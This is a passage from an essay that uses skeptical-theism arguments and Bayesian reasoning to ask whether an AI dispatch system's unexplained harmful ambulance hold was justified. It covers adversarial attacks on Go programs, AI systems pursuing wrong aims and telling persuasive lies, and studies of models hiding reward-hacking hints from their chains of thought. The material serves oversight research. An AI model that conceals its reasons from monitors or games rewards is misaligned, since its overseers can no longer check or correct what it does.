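The reversal requires the system to invent reasons mainly for its unjustified holds. Suppose it also invents a reason for half of the justified holds whose real reason the investigators miss. Then 90 justified and 50 unjustified holds remain unexplained, so 64 per cent of the unexplained holds are justified, the same share as if the system never invented reasons. Of the holds with a convincing reason, 110 were justified and 50 were not, so 69 per cent were justified. If a system invents reasons indiscriminately, its explanations are therefore nearly worthless as evidence, but the absence of an explanation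 is as informative as before.

The city could estimate both chances from its fifty invented nights. It could estimate v from the nights with a good reason built in, and s by counting how often the investigators report a convincing reason on the nights without one.

People who infer from a failed search that there was no good reason assume that v is high and s is fairly low. Those who would suspend judgement think that v is low, or that nobody can know it. People who give a reliable system the benefit of the doubt are mostly making a claim about the prior odds. The rule that unexplained harm counts as unjustified does not depend on any of these figures, but it works badly if s is high.

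### Returning to the prior

Suppose a skeptic persuades the city that its search was useless, with both v and s at zero. The failed search then leaves the city's prior odds unchanged. In the example these are 2 to 1, so the city should think that the hold was probably justified. But if 100 of every 1,000 decisions were unsound, rather than 10, there would be about 9 justified harmful-looking decisions for every 50 unjustified ones. If the city accepted the same argument about human limits, it would then be 85 per cent confident that the hold was unjustified. With only one unsound decision in 1,000, it would be about 95 per cent confident that the hold was justified.

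Defenders of suspended judgement therefore have to do more than block the inference from seeing no good reason to there being none. They also have to argue that the prior odds of the system having a good reason are close to even, or that nobody can know them.

The prior also depends on how often sound decisions look harmful. If the figure were 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, every 1,000 decisions would include about fifty justified ones that look harmful and five unjustified ones, so the odds that a harmful-looking decision was justified would be about 10 to 1. Somebody who thinks the system often has good reasons that people cannot see is in effect proposing a higher figure. At 5 per cent, they should expect about 55 harmful-looking decisions in every 1,000, rather than 15, which the city can check by counting them.

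*Reply to Rowe* (Bergmann and Howard-Snyder 2001) discusses an example of Rowe's in which both the prior and the detection chance are one half. Smith is as likely to be in town this evening as not, and if he is in town, he is as likely to be at a certain concert as not. If we learn that he is not at the concert, the probability that he is in town should fall from one half to one third. Rowe reasons about God in the same way. He starts with even odds that God exists and supposes that, if God exists, there is an even chance that a good known to us justifies the horrendous evils we see. Since we find that no known good does, he concludes that God's existence is less likely than not.

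Bergmann and Howard-Snyder accept the arithmetic but reject the second figure. If God's reasons would nearly always lie outside the goods people know of, people should expect to find no justification among those goods, and failing to find one hardly lowers the probability that God exists. They think people cannot tell whether the figure is high, low or middling. Their objection concerns the detection chance and does not affect the prior, so a person who accepts it returns to even odds only if they began there, as Rowe stipulated for the example.

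The false-reason chance is zero in Rowe's argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if there is no God, then nothing justifies God in permitting anything, so no known good does. The chance is above zero for a dispatch system, because the system exists whether or not it had a good reason, and it or its supplier can offer a bad one.

### Goodness and the prior

Theists defend the existence of a perfectly good God, whose goodness rules out pointless evils. Someone with strong independent grounds for believing in such a God therefore has equally strong grounds for thinking that the fawn's suffering was justified. The suffering may count against God's existence, but it cannot show that God exists and has bad aims.

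People are still trying to find out what an AI system's aims are, and a harmful-looking hold is evidence about them. Suppose the city is 90 per cent sure that the system aims to save lives rather than to maximise the number of calls answered, and such holds are four times as common from a system with the wrong aim. After one hold, the city should be about 69 per cent sure that the system aims to save lives. After a second, linked to the first only through the system's aim, it should be 36 per cent sure. The prior odds that the next hold is justified also fall.

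God's knowledge and goodness come together by definition, so a believer can reason that a mind so far above ours would have good reasons we cannot see. A more capable dispatch system might have subtler good reasons, but it might also pursue a wrong target more effectively and explain itself more persuasively. The system's greater ability may therefore lower v and raise s without improving the prior odds.

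Even in the religious case, Rowe thinks that superior knowledge gives the skeptic little support. Wykstra had argued that God grasps goods beyond human understanding, and that the goods served by much suffering are therefore probably beyond it too. Rowe replied that this does not follow, because such goods would involve the people who suffered, and people would probably know of them once they occurred. They would stay hidden if they occurred only at the end of the world or in another form of existence. Rowe calls the claim that an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good being exists "restricted" theism. It does not predict hidden goods, though "expanded" theism, which adds claims about an afterlife or a last judgement, may well do so.

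A defender of the dispatch system faces the same difficulty. Even if the system has more information than the dispatchers, it doesn't follow that its reasons for making callers wait are usually invisible to them. If it held the ambulance for people in a burning theatre, investigators would normally find evidence of the fire. To predict that they will find nothing, the defender has to assume both that the system has good aims and that the dangers it responds to tend to leave no trace.

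These suppositions make the failed search less surprising, but they also make the defence less probable before the search. If the defender is 80 per cent confident that the system has good aims, and thinks a system with good aims would have an untraceable good reason for one in ten harmful-looking holds, the defence has a prior probability of 8 per cent.

### The argument from silence

Rowe thinks the comparison between God and the parents of a small child counts against believers. Loving parents do all they can to be with a child in hospital, to comfort the child, and to explain the treatment as far as the child can follow it. Unlike good parents, Rowe writes, "God has been on holiday for centuries." Many people have suffered terribly without any sense that God was present or cared about them, and Rowe refers anyone who doubts this to the literature on the victims of the Holocaust.

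The argument does not assume that people could understand God's reasons. Parents who cannot explain an operation to a two-year-old can still hold the child's hand. So even if v is very low, the absence of both explanation and comfort may be evidence against a loving God. According to *The 'Loving Parent' analogy* (2017), a crucial part of Rowe's case is the claim that God would make every sufferer aware of his comfort.

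Bergmann's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, applies the skeptical argument again, this time to God's silence. God would not leave people to suffer in silence unless the silence served an outweighing good, but people can't tell whether it does if they don't know whether the goods they know of are representative of all goods. Rowe grants that it is logically possible that the silence serves such a good. He also says that skeptical theists have somewhat diminished his confidence in the inference from known goods to all goods.

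The concession is a small one, because something can be logically possible and still very improbable. The argument from silence needs only the claim that silence is less likely if a loving God exists than if no God exists. Bergmann denies that people can make this comparison either. To agree with him, they have to set aside most of what they believe about love, which is a greater sacrifice than admitting that they don't know why fawns burn.

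If a dispatch system cannot explain its actions, the lack of an explanation does not change the odds that a hold was justified. The same was true of the official in Gibraltar who never gave reasons. But if the system can attach a note to any hold, and does so for 95 per cent of justified holds and 40 per cent of unjustified ones, a missing note is twelve times as likely when the hold was unjustified. If the odds were initially 2 to 1 that the hold was justified, a missing note lowers the probability to 14 per cent.

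A reply like Bergmann's is that the system might have kept quiet about a fire because an announcement would have caused a crush at the exits. But it could have told the dispatcher privately, and the city can require it to do so every time. If, under that requirement, it holds an ambulance and reports nothing, a fault or a failure to follow the instruction is a much more plausible explanation than hidden benefits of silence.

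The city can also question the system, which Rowe could not do with God. It can put the same question in several ways and compare the answers with the records. The problem is then how to weigh testimony rather than silence. An answer changes the odds by a factor of v/s, so it is weak evidence if the system would have said much the same about an unjustified hold.

### If nobody can know the likelihoods

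All these calculations require probabilities, and some philosophers doubt that anyone has them. Draper writes in *Where skeptical theism fails, skeptical atheism prevails* that, to be strong evidence against God, a fact about evil must be many times more likely if God does not exist than if God does. Bergmann objected to Draper's comparison because it requires the fact's likelihood if God exists, and he says that no range narrower than 0 to 1 seems right for that likelihood.

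Climenhaga argues in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts* that this reply undermines the theist's own position. In an illustration, theism starts with a probability of 90 per cent, and the evils people observe have a probability of one in a thousand if God exists and one in ten if not. The odds of theism then fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 100, or about 8 per cent. A skeptical theist objects that the probability of these evils if God exists could be anything, not just one in a thousand. If it were 1, the probability of theism would rise to about 99 per cent, and if it were 0, theism would fall to 0. Somebody who knows nothing about this probability therefore cannot say whether theism is probable.

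More evidence would not help either, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Somebody who prayed for a sign and saw the stars rearrange to spell out the Nicene Creed still could not say that God probably exists. Climenhaga rejects total ignorance because this result is absurd. Climenhaga thinks a theist who insists on total ignorance ought to be agnostic, because a rational belief has to respond to how much the evidence supports it, and total ignorance would hide that.

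One objection is that people know some probabilities without knowing others that are mathematically related to them. They know that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads on the next toss without knowing the probability that it lands heads and then lands heads on exactly 53 of the following 100 tosses. Climenhaga accepts this but argues that the probability of a cause given its effects is different. Suppose a coin flip chooses between an urn with one black and two white balls and an urn with one of each, and somebody draws a white ball. The odds are 4 to 3 that it came from the first urn, and nobody could work that out without knowing what the urns contain. God's existence would be part of the explanation of what the world is like, so people have to estimate its probability from how strongly it predicts the world.

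The argument does not require an exact figure for every likelihood. Climenhaga gives the example of someone who ties their left shoe first one morning. They may have no idea how probable that was, but they can see that it was equally probable whether or not God exists, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Similarly, a person can see that one tree is about twice as tall as another without knowing the height of either.

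Climenhaga argues that if a theist may believe in God because theism might, for all anyone knows, be highly probable, then an atheist may believe that there is no God on the same grounds. Someone could also believe that a meteorite will wipe out most of humanity tomorrow, since nobody would know how likely God is to allow that either.

If the argument is right, anyone who cites total ignorance of v to resist the inference from a failed search cannot then trust the system because of its record. With prior odds of 2 to 1 and s at zero, total ignorance of v means the chance of a justification could be anything from 0 to 67 per cent. A better record would raise the upper limit but not the lower one. The city could still find the fire, and then it would know. Climenhaga similarly allows that a probability could be learned in some other way, but points out that the conclusion would then rest entirely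 on the new information.

In *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, Simek (2025) accepts Climenhaga's argument and considers a fallback position for skeptical theists. They might concede that people can estimate how likely the whole collection of observed evils is if God exists, but deny that people can estimate this for each single evil. Simek thinks this fails because the probability of the collection depends on the probabilities of its members. People judge that a world full of brutal violence against children would be unlikely if God existed because they judge each such act unlikely.

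One reply appeals to the paradox of the preface. An author believes every claim in a book and still expects the book to contain a mistake, so it seems possible to judge a collection without judging its parts in the same way. Simek answers that the author has independent grounds for expecting a mistake, because earlier work turned out to contain errors. A theist would need comparable grounds, such as an account of why God would create a world that could contain this much evil. But skeptical theists doubt that people can judge God's reasons, which limits the account they can give.

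The reply works better for a city, which can have the kind of grounds the author has. Suppose its staff have established the truth about several hundred harmful-looking holds and found that two thirds were justified. Even if they do not know why the latest hold happened, they know something about how likely it is to be justified. Unless something sets it apart from the others, that chance is about two thirds before the search.

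Climenhaga suggests a more modest position for skeptical theists. They could say that the likelihood of evil is higher than people would otherwise think, rather than that human limits make it unknowable. For the city, this means accepting a rough range for v. If the invented nights show that v lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and s is close to zero, then after a failed search the chance that the hold was justified is between 38 and 58 per cent.

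## Whether people would recognise a good reason

How often investigators detect a good reason depends on how much they have to work out themselves. Suppose the system held the ambulance because a fire was starting in a theatre. Without a hint, the investigators would have to think of the theatre themselves. If somebody suggested it, they would only have to follow the reasoning that three smoke detectors had gone off in a full building with narrow exits, so several people would probably need an ambulance within half an hour. They would then have to check whether this was true, perhaps by looking for scorched wiring.

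A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Many chess players can follow a combination in a book that they would never have found themselves, and anyone can check that a key opens a door without understanding the lock. An inquiry that would find only one in ten good reasons on its own might confirm nine in ten if somebody suggested them.

### A discovery that was easy to check

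Mathematics provided an unusually clear example in 2026. The Jacobian conjecture was a long-standing claim about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends any two points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that such a map sends any two points to different places, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

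On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Their computer-checked verification has the same date.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao says the counterexample is extremely quick to check. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Finding the map was much harder. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients had to be zero, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been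 highly unlikely to succeed.

Understanding why the map works took longer than checking it. Tao sets out a geometric explanation in which the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, in which a complicated-looking space is shown to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation. They explain which terms appear in the map but leave its coefficients as an open problem.

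A mathematician who argued in June 2026 that there was probably no counterexample, since nobody had found one, would have been wrong. Many conjectures that resisted refutation have turned out to be true, so one such failure doesn't show that the inference usually fails. But it does show that a failed search may be poor evidence of what a more capable searcher would find. Once the map was public, though, people didn't need to suspend judgement about it, even if they couldn't see how anyone would have thought of it.

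The case for suspending judgement about the ambulance likewise weakens once somebody proposes a reason, and it is weakest if the investigators can check that reason.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Some reasons may be too complicated for people to follow even when a system states them. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes two such claims about a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains. "Unexplainability" means that some decisions have no explanation that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. "Incomprehensibility" means that, for some decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

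Yampolskiy begins with a lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred, with the network's weights, would be of little use to anyone. One that named only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy next compares explanation to compression, because a useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every string of digits without losing information. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits and only 1,023 shorter ones, so at least two would have to share a shorter version, and nobody could tell from it which was meant. A system could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy objects that it would then pass up better ones.

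Yampolskiy also says that an ideal explanation would prove the decision correct. If a chess program sacrifices its queen, for example, the proof could be that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. But some proofs are too long for anyone to read, and the logician Kurt Gödel showed that some mathematical truths have no proof within a given formal system. Yampolskiy concludes that if decisions are like mathematical claims, some have no explanation that people could understand.

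In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list both claims as unproven and note that they rest on equating explanation with proof, among other assumptions. They count a separate incomprehensibility result as proven, but in that result, comprehending something means producing a proof.

The compression argument shows that some strings can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that an AI's decisions are among them. A network that predicts fires well has presumably picked up regularities in its data, and regularities make compression possible. Gödel's theorem is even less relevant to the ambulance case, since it gives no reason to think that "this vehicle should stay at the station" is an unprovable truth. The lender's network is the more serious worry, because real networks do combine many small contributions.

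### The whole computation or a sufficient reason

Yampolskiy seems to use "accurate" to mean "complete" in his definitions. But an explanation can leave things out and still be true. Suppose an applicant's monthly debt payments exceed her income, and the network would refuse anyone in that position whatever the other 98 facts were. Telling her so gives her a short, true and sufficient reason for the refusal. But if the refusal depended on small contributions from all hundred facts, Yampolskiy is right that naming two of them would mislead her.

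Even then, people would lack a full account of the motivating reason, but a justifying reason can be short even when the computation was enormous. The forced checkmate justifies the queen sacrifice to anyone who plays through the 12 moves, however many positions the program examined. Similarly, nobody needs to know how Claude Fable arrived at its map to see that the map refutes the conjecture.

Practical decisions are harder to judge than chess moves, because a reason is sufficient only if nothing outweighs it. Checkmate is enough to justify a move because winning is the whole point of chess, but a theatre fire wouldn't by itself justify the decision about the ambulance, since another vehicle might have been free two streets away. The investigators would have to confirm both that there was a fire and that the city had no better way of covering it. With a dozen ambulances on duty, they could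 check the alternatives in an afternoon.

A good reason is hard to recognise when the decision depended on hundreds of weak signals. People may still be able to follow a different kind of reason, such as a forecast with a good track record. Suppose the system forecast a 60 per cent chance of a major incident within twenty minutes, and over five years such incidents followed about 60 per cent of similar forecasts. A dispatcher could give the forecast some weight without being able to retrace how the system reached it, and the city could check the record by counting. The record is a less reliable guide on a night unlike any the system has dealt with before.

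Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced AI could tell highly believable lies, fitted to what its listeners know and can understand. An explanation may therefore be easy to follow because it was fitted to its audience, not because the facts are simple. Investigators who understand an explanation still have to check it to avoid being deceived.

### Questions closed to human minds

A reason might also depend on concepts that no human can form. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be unable to grasp a property or a theory because it cannot form the necessary concepts. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and McGinn saw no reason to think that humans have no such limits. His main example was the link between the brain and consciousness, which he thought has a natural explanation that people cannot understand.

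The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls humans universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, a superior mind can differ from a human one only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with writing and machines.

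People can carry out a computation without understanding it. Given enough time, someone with a pencil could do every multiplication in the dispatch system's network and still have no idea why the ambulance stayed put. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, which people can also carry out, but an accident inquiry doesn't have centuries to do it. Yampolskiy allows that people might in theory comprehend a superintelligence's explanations with infinite time, but argues that they will fail in practice. He and Deutsch may disagree less on this point than their conclusions suggest.

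McGinn's argument about consciousness makes it credible that there are some explanations people can't understand, but not that an AI's reasons for doing harm are often among them. Consciousness may be a special case, while a dispatch decision concerns familiar things such as fires, roads and patients. People can also test some predictions of a theory they can't understand, as when someone who knows no meteorology checks whether it rained as forecast.

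Some evidence also suggests that minds with very different origins can share concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. This doesn't show that everything in the program has a human counterpart.

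### Strange moves that proved good

In board games, people can often find out later whether a baffling decision was a good one. In March 2016 another Google DeepMind program, AlphaGo, played the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Google DeepMind says that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of AlphaGo playing its 37th move in the second game. Hassabis (2026), who helped to create the program, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, he says, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win, and he calls the move decisive. The professional player An Younggil also praised it, but thought that the lead changed several times before the endgame.

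Later in that game, commentators took move 167 for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. They expected a strong player to build up a lead, but AlphaGo's objective was to maximise its probability of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty points. In this case the observers needed to know the program's objective more than its calculations. But knowing the objective can also make a bad decision intelligible. If the dispatch system was maximising the number of calls answered, that would explain the hold without justifying it.

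Move 37 is famous because it worked, so it is weak evidence of how often baffling moves are good or how often experts see the point of them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) provide some figures on the second question. They extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity and found chess positions to illustrate them. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

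Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first chose moves in positions that called for these concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
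| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters found 25 per cent of AlphaZero's moves before the teaching and 47 per cent after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one position a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put it on a different square, where a pawn could drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although this looks like a wasted move, the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. Without that advance, a queen sacrifice AlphaZero had planned for later would lose the game. The grandmaster missed the idea, but called it clever after seeing the calculations.

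Some of the best players in the world missed three quarters of the moves at first. The positions were deliberately difficult, so experts would presumably do better on ordinary ones. If an inquiry had a 25 per cent chance of detecting a good reason when there was one, and never accepted a false reason, a failed search would raise the probability that there was no good reason from 50 to only 57 per cent.

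The gain after teaching is less certain. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves. They had also discarded the 97.6 per cent of candidate concepts that the weaker program couldn't learn. Some of those were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the figure doesn't mean that people could never learn them, but the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the last round but chose another, apparently because they didn't trust the idea behind it.

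People may also get better at recognising a good reason over the years. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depended on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence was stronger after AlphaGo's victory, and closer to the level in strong programs' games. It began rising around 2008, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, and people can copy a program's style without understanding it. Still, a city that measures its investigators' detection chance should probably measure it again after they have worked with the system for a few years.

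### Blunders that an amateur can see

Very strong programs also make moves that are as terrible as they look. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo lost 97 per cent of 1,000 games to this program while using enough search to outplay any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

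The attacking program plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that human players avoid. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was over 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90 per cent of games.

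KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attack stopped working, but after further training the attacking program won 47 per cent of games against the repaired version.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three later repairs by training new attackers. The attackers won 56 per cent of games against a version of KataGo given much more of the same special training, 42 per cent against a version produced by nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and 78 per cent against a program built on a different type of neural network. Each defending program searched about 65,000 positions per move. The repairs made attacks harder, but none stopped them, even though amateurs easily learn to recognise the dangerous shapes.

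An amateur who saw no good reason for these moves would have been right, despite KataGo's record, so a great difference in skill is not enough to discredit the weaker player's judgement. However, the attackers had trained specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses. People had used the program for years without exploiting this weakness, so in ordinary games a strange move by KataGo was probably still good. The ambulance system has no such opponent, but an unusual combination of events might expose a similar weakness.

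A move that causes a visible loss isn't always a blunder. Sacrificing a queen can be brilliant if the player gets enough in return before the game ends. KataGo lost its ring of stones and got nothing that made up for it. The city could check whether the hold brought any benefit within the few hours that a dispatch system plans ahead.

### Where no rule settles who was right

Results in Go and formal mathematics are easy to check, because a game of Go has a winner and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. The factual part of a practical decision, such as whether there was a fire in the theatre, may be just as easy to check. It is harder to establish what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

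A chess player who doubts a move can set up the position again and try another. This is particularly useful when the move was meant to prevent something. In the grandmaster study, one of AlphaZero's queen moves stopped an enemy knight from reaching a good square, and a player can reveal that threat by making a different move. The city can't go back and send the ambulance. It can simulate the night, but the simulation will reveal a danger only if its designers included that kind of danger.

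People who agree on the facts and the alternatives still have to weigh them. Suppose holding the ambulance meant almost certain death for the caller, and sending it meant a 30 per cent chance that four people would die in the theatre. The expected number of deaths is about 1 if the ambulance stays and 1.2 if it goes, which slightly favours holding it. Many people would still say that the city owed the ambulance to the person who had already called, and no experiment could settle whether they are right.

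People can check a mathematical result without understanding why it is true, but they can hardly check a moral argument they can't follow, because they have to consider whether they can accept its premises and its conclusion. This strengthens the case for suspending judgement about purely moral reasons. Whole societies once failed to see what was wrong with slavery, and an AI might notice considerations that people miss today. But enslaved people could state their complaint, and others refused to accept it. The example shows that people overlook or reject good moral reasons, not that some moral reasons are beyond human understanding.

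Accepting a moral reason from an AI is also riskier because there is no independent check on it. Chess players who follow bad arguments for their moves eventually lose games, but a bad argument for letting a caller die may go on persuading people for years. The false-reason chance is therefore likely to be higher for moral arguments than for claims about smoke detectors.

A city can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance which calls take priority and how much danger to others justifies a delay. Investigators can then check whether the hold followed those rules. They could conclude that the system broke the rules without claiming to know that no deeper moral reason supported the hold.

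## Whether explanations and interpretability can reveal the reason

The system may supply a reason for the hold that investigators have not thought of. It may have written out its reasoning before it acted, it may be able to answer questions afterwards, and engineers can examine its internal activity. Investigators can check any reason they find against the city's records, just as mathematicians could check the map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture.

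The investigators may also want to know whether the system acted on that reason. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the decision. Suppose the system held the ambulance because of the rota error and afterwards cited a real fire. Its explanation would be unfaithful, though the fire might still justify the hold. Faithfulness matters most when the investigators are judging the system's aims or have no other way to check what it reports.

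### Reasoning written before the decision

Suppose the dispatch system runs on a large language model. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text called a chain of thought. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the written reasoning can influence the decision. But the model also does a great deal of calculation to produce each piece, and the chain of thought need not include everything that affects the result.

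*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

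In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where they could earn rewards by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Given results like these, the omission of a factor from a chain of thought is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to some question, and that the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If its chain of thought leaves the hint out, the chance that the hint influenced the answer falls only from 50 to 43 per cent. A dispatch log with no reference to the number of calls answered per shift would be similarly weak evidence that the system was not maximising that number.

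A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it may need to write down the steps of a long plan to carry it out. A chain of thought is therefore probably better at revealing complicated schemes than small biases. In the city's case, a preference for quick jobs is more like a small bias, so the chain of thought may not reveal it.

The models in the hint study are now old, but in its 2026 assessment of four incidents involving its models, Anthropic warned that language models still do not always put all of their thinking into the chain of thought. Anthropic also found that editing the evidence could change what Claude Mythos 5 wrote about its situation without clearly changing what it did, which suggests that the model's action did not depend much on the belief it had stated.

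### Answers to later questions

Investigators can also ask a model why it acted. Anthropic does this by cutting off the record of an episode at some point, adding a question from a human, and generating the model's reply, as if somebody had interrupted it. The question can be about something missing from the chain of thought. For example, an investigator could stop the dispatch system just before the hold and ask whether it expects another emergency and how ill it thinks the caller is.

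The answers depend on how the question is asked. Anthropic reports that a model often responds differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" Claude Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

Even an honest answer may be wrong, because a model may not have access to the reason it acted. It can instead infer a plausible reason from the log of its decision, as an outsider would. The city could test for this by giving the same log to a different model. If both models give the same explanation, the dispatch system's answer may come from the log alone. But if the dispatch system can predict how it would have acted had the caller been younger or the shift nearly over, and the other model can't, it probably has some access to its own workings.

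Anthropic says that in practice it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a sensible reason to start with them, but the hint study shows that a readable chain of thought can still omit the main influence on an answer. Experience with such text therefore helps only if researchers also check their interpretations against cases where they know the cause.

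### An explanation built into the decision

A self-driving car that stops for no visible reason presents the same problem as the hold, except that people can rerun the scene. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) describe a method called CW-Net in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They tested it on a real car belonging to the company Motional.

The car's planner considers 146 possible paths, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and follows the one with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the last step of the scoring. It turns the network's internal numbers into scores for a few concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new final layer then scores the paths using only those concept scores, so the concepts must have produced the choice. Replacing that step made almost no difference to how well the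 planner drove in simulations.

On a private track, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the reason. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place.

The planner also stopped the car short of a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, while the display indicated that the car was too close to parked vehicles. When the driver moved the car away from them, it set off again. In this test the researchers used a simpler version of CW-Net that ran alongside the planner without feeding into its choices, so the design did not guarantee that the explanation was faithful, but the car's behaviour supported it.

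In the third case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. Kenny and colleagues later found that nobody had set up the planner to receive information about cyclists, and that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had braked each time.

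In all three track cases, an experienced driver who had watched the car do the same thing repeatedly was wrong about the cause. In a follow-up study, most people who watched recordings initially held similar beliefs. After seeing CW-Net's explanations, eight of nine Motional staff and 27 of 30 members of the public better understood why the car had acted as it did. In a separate study of 100 people, those who saw the explanations were better at understanding surprising events and at predicting what the car would do if the situation changed. The track cases were chosen because they were surprising, so they do not show how often drivers misunderstand a car's behavior in ordinary traffic.

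CW-Net's concepts were often false descriptions of the road. On average, in tests on recorded driving, it was right 23 per cent of the time when it reported a concept, though it caught 77 per cent of the cases in which a concept applied. Kenny and colleagues argue that these errors can be useful because they may reveal what the planner itself fails to tell apart. In the phantom vehicle case, for example, CW-Net reported a stopped vehicle ahead when there was none, but the planner was probably treating the situation as if there were one.

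The explanation also gave only part of the cause. It gave the type of situation the planner had recognised, but not what made that stretch of track look like a stopped vehicle. Removing the cone showed only that the cone was not necessary.

A dispatch system could have a similar layer, with concepts such as "larger emergency expected", "crew unavailable" and "long job". A high score for "long job" before the hold would be important evidence of a bad aim. But CW-Net had only eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, and its designers chose them all. If the dispatch system had a kind of good reason that no dispatcher had thought of, the layer would have no concept for it. The system would either be unable to act on that reason or represent it as a misleading mixture of the existing concepts.

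### Reading internal activity

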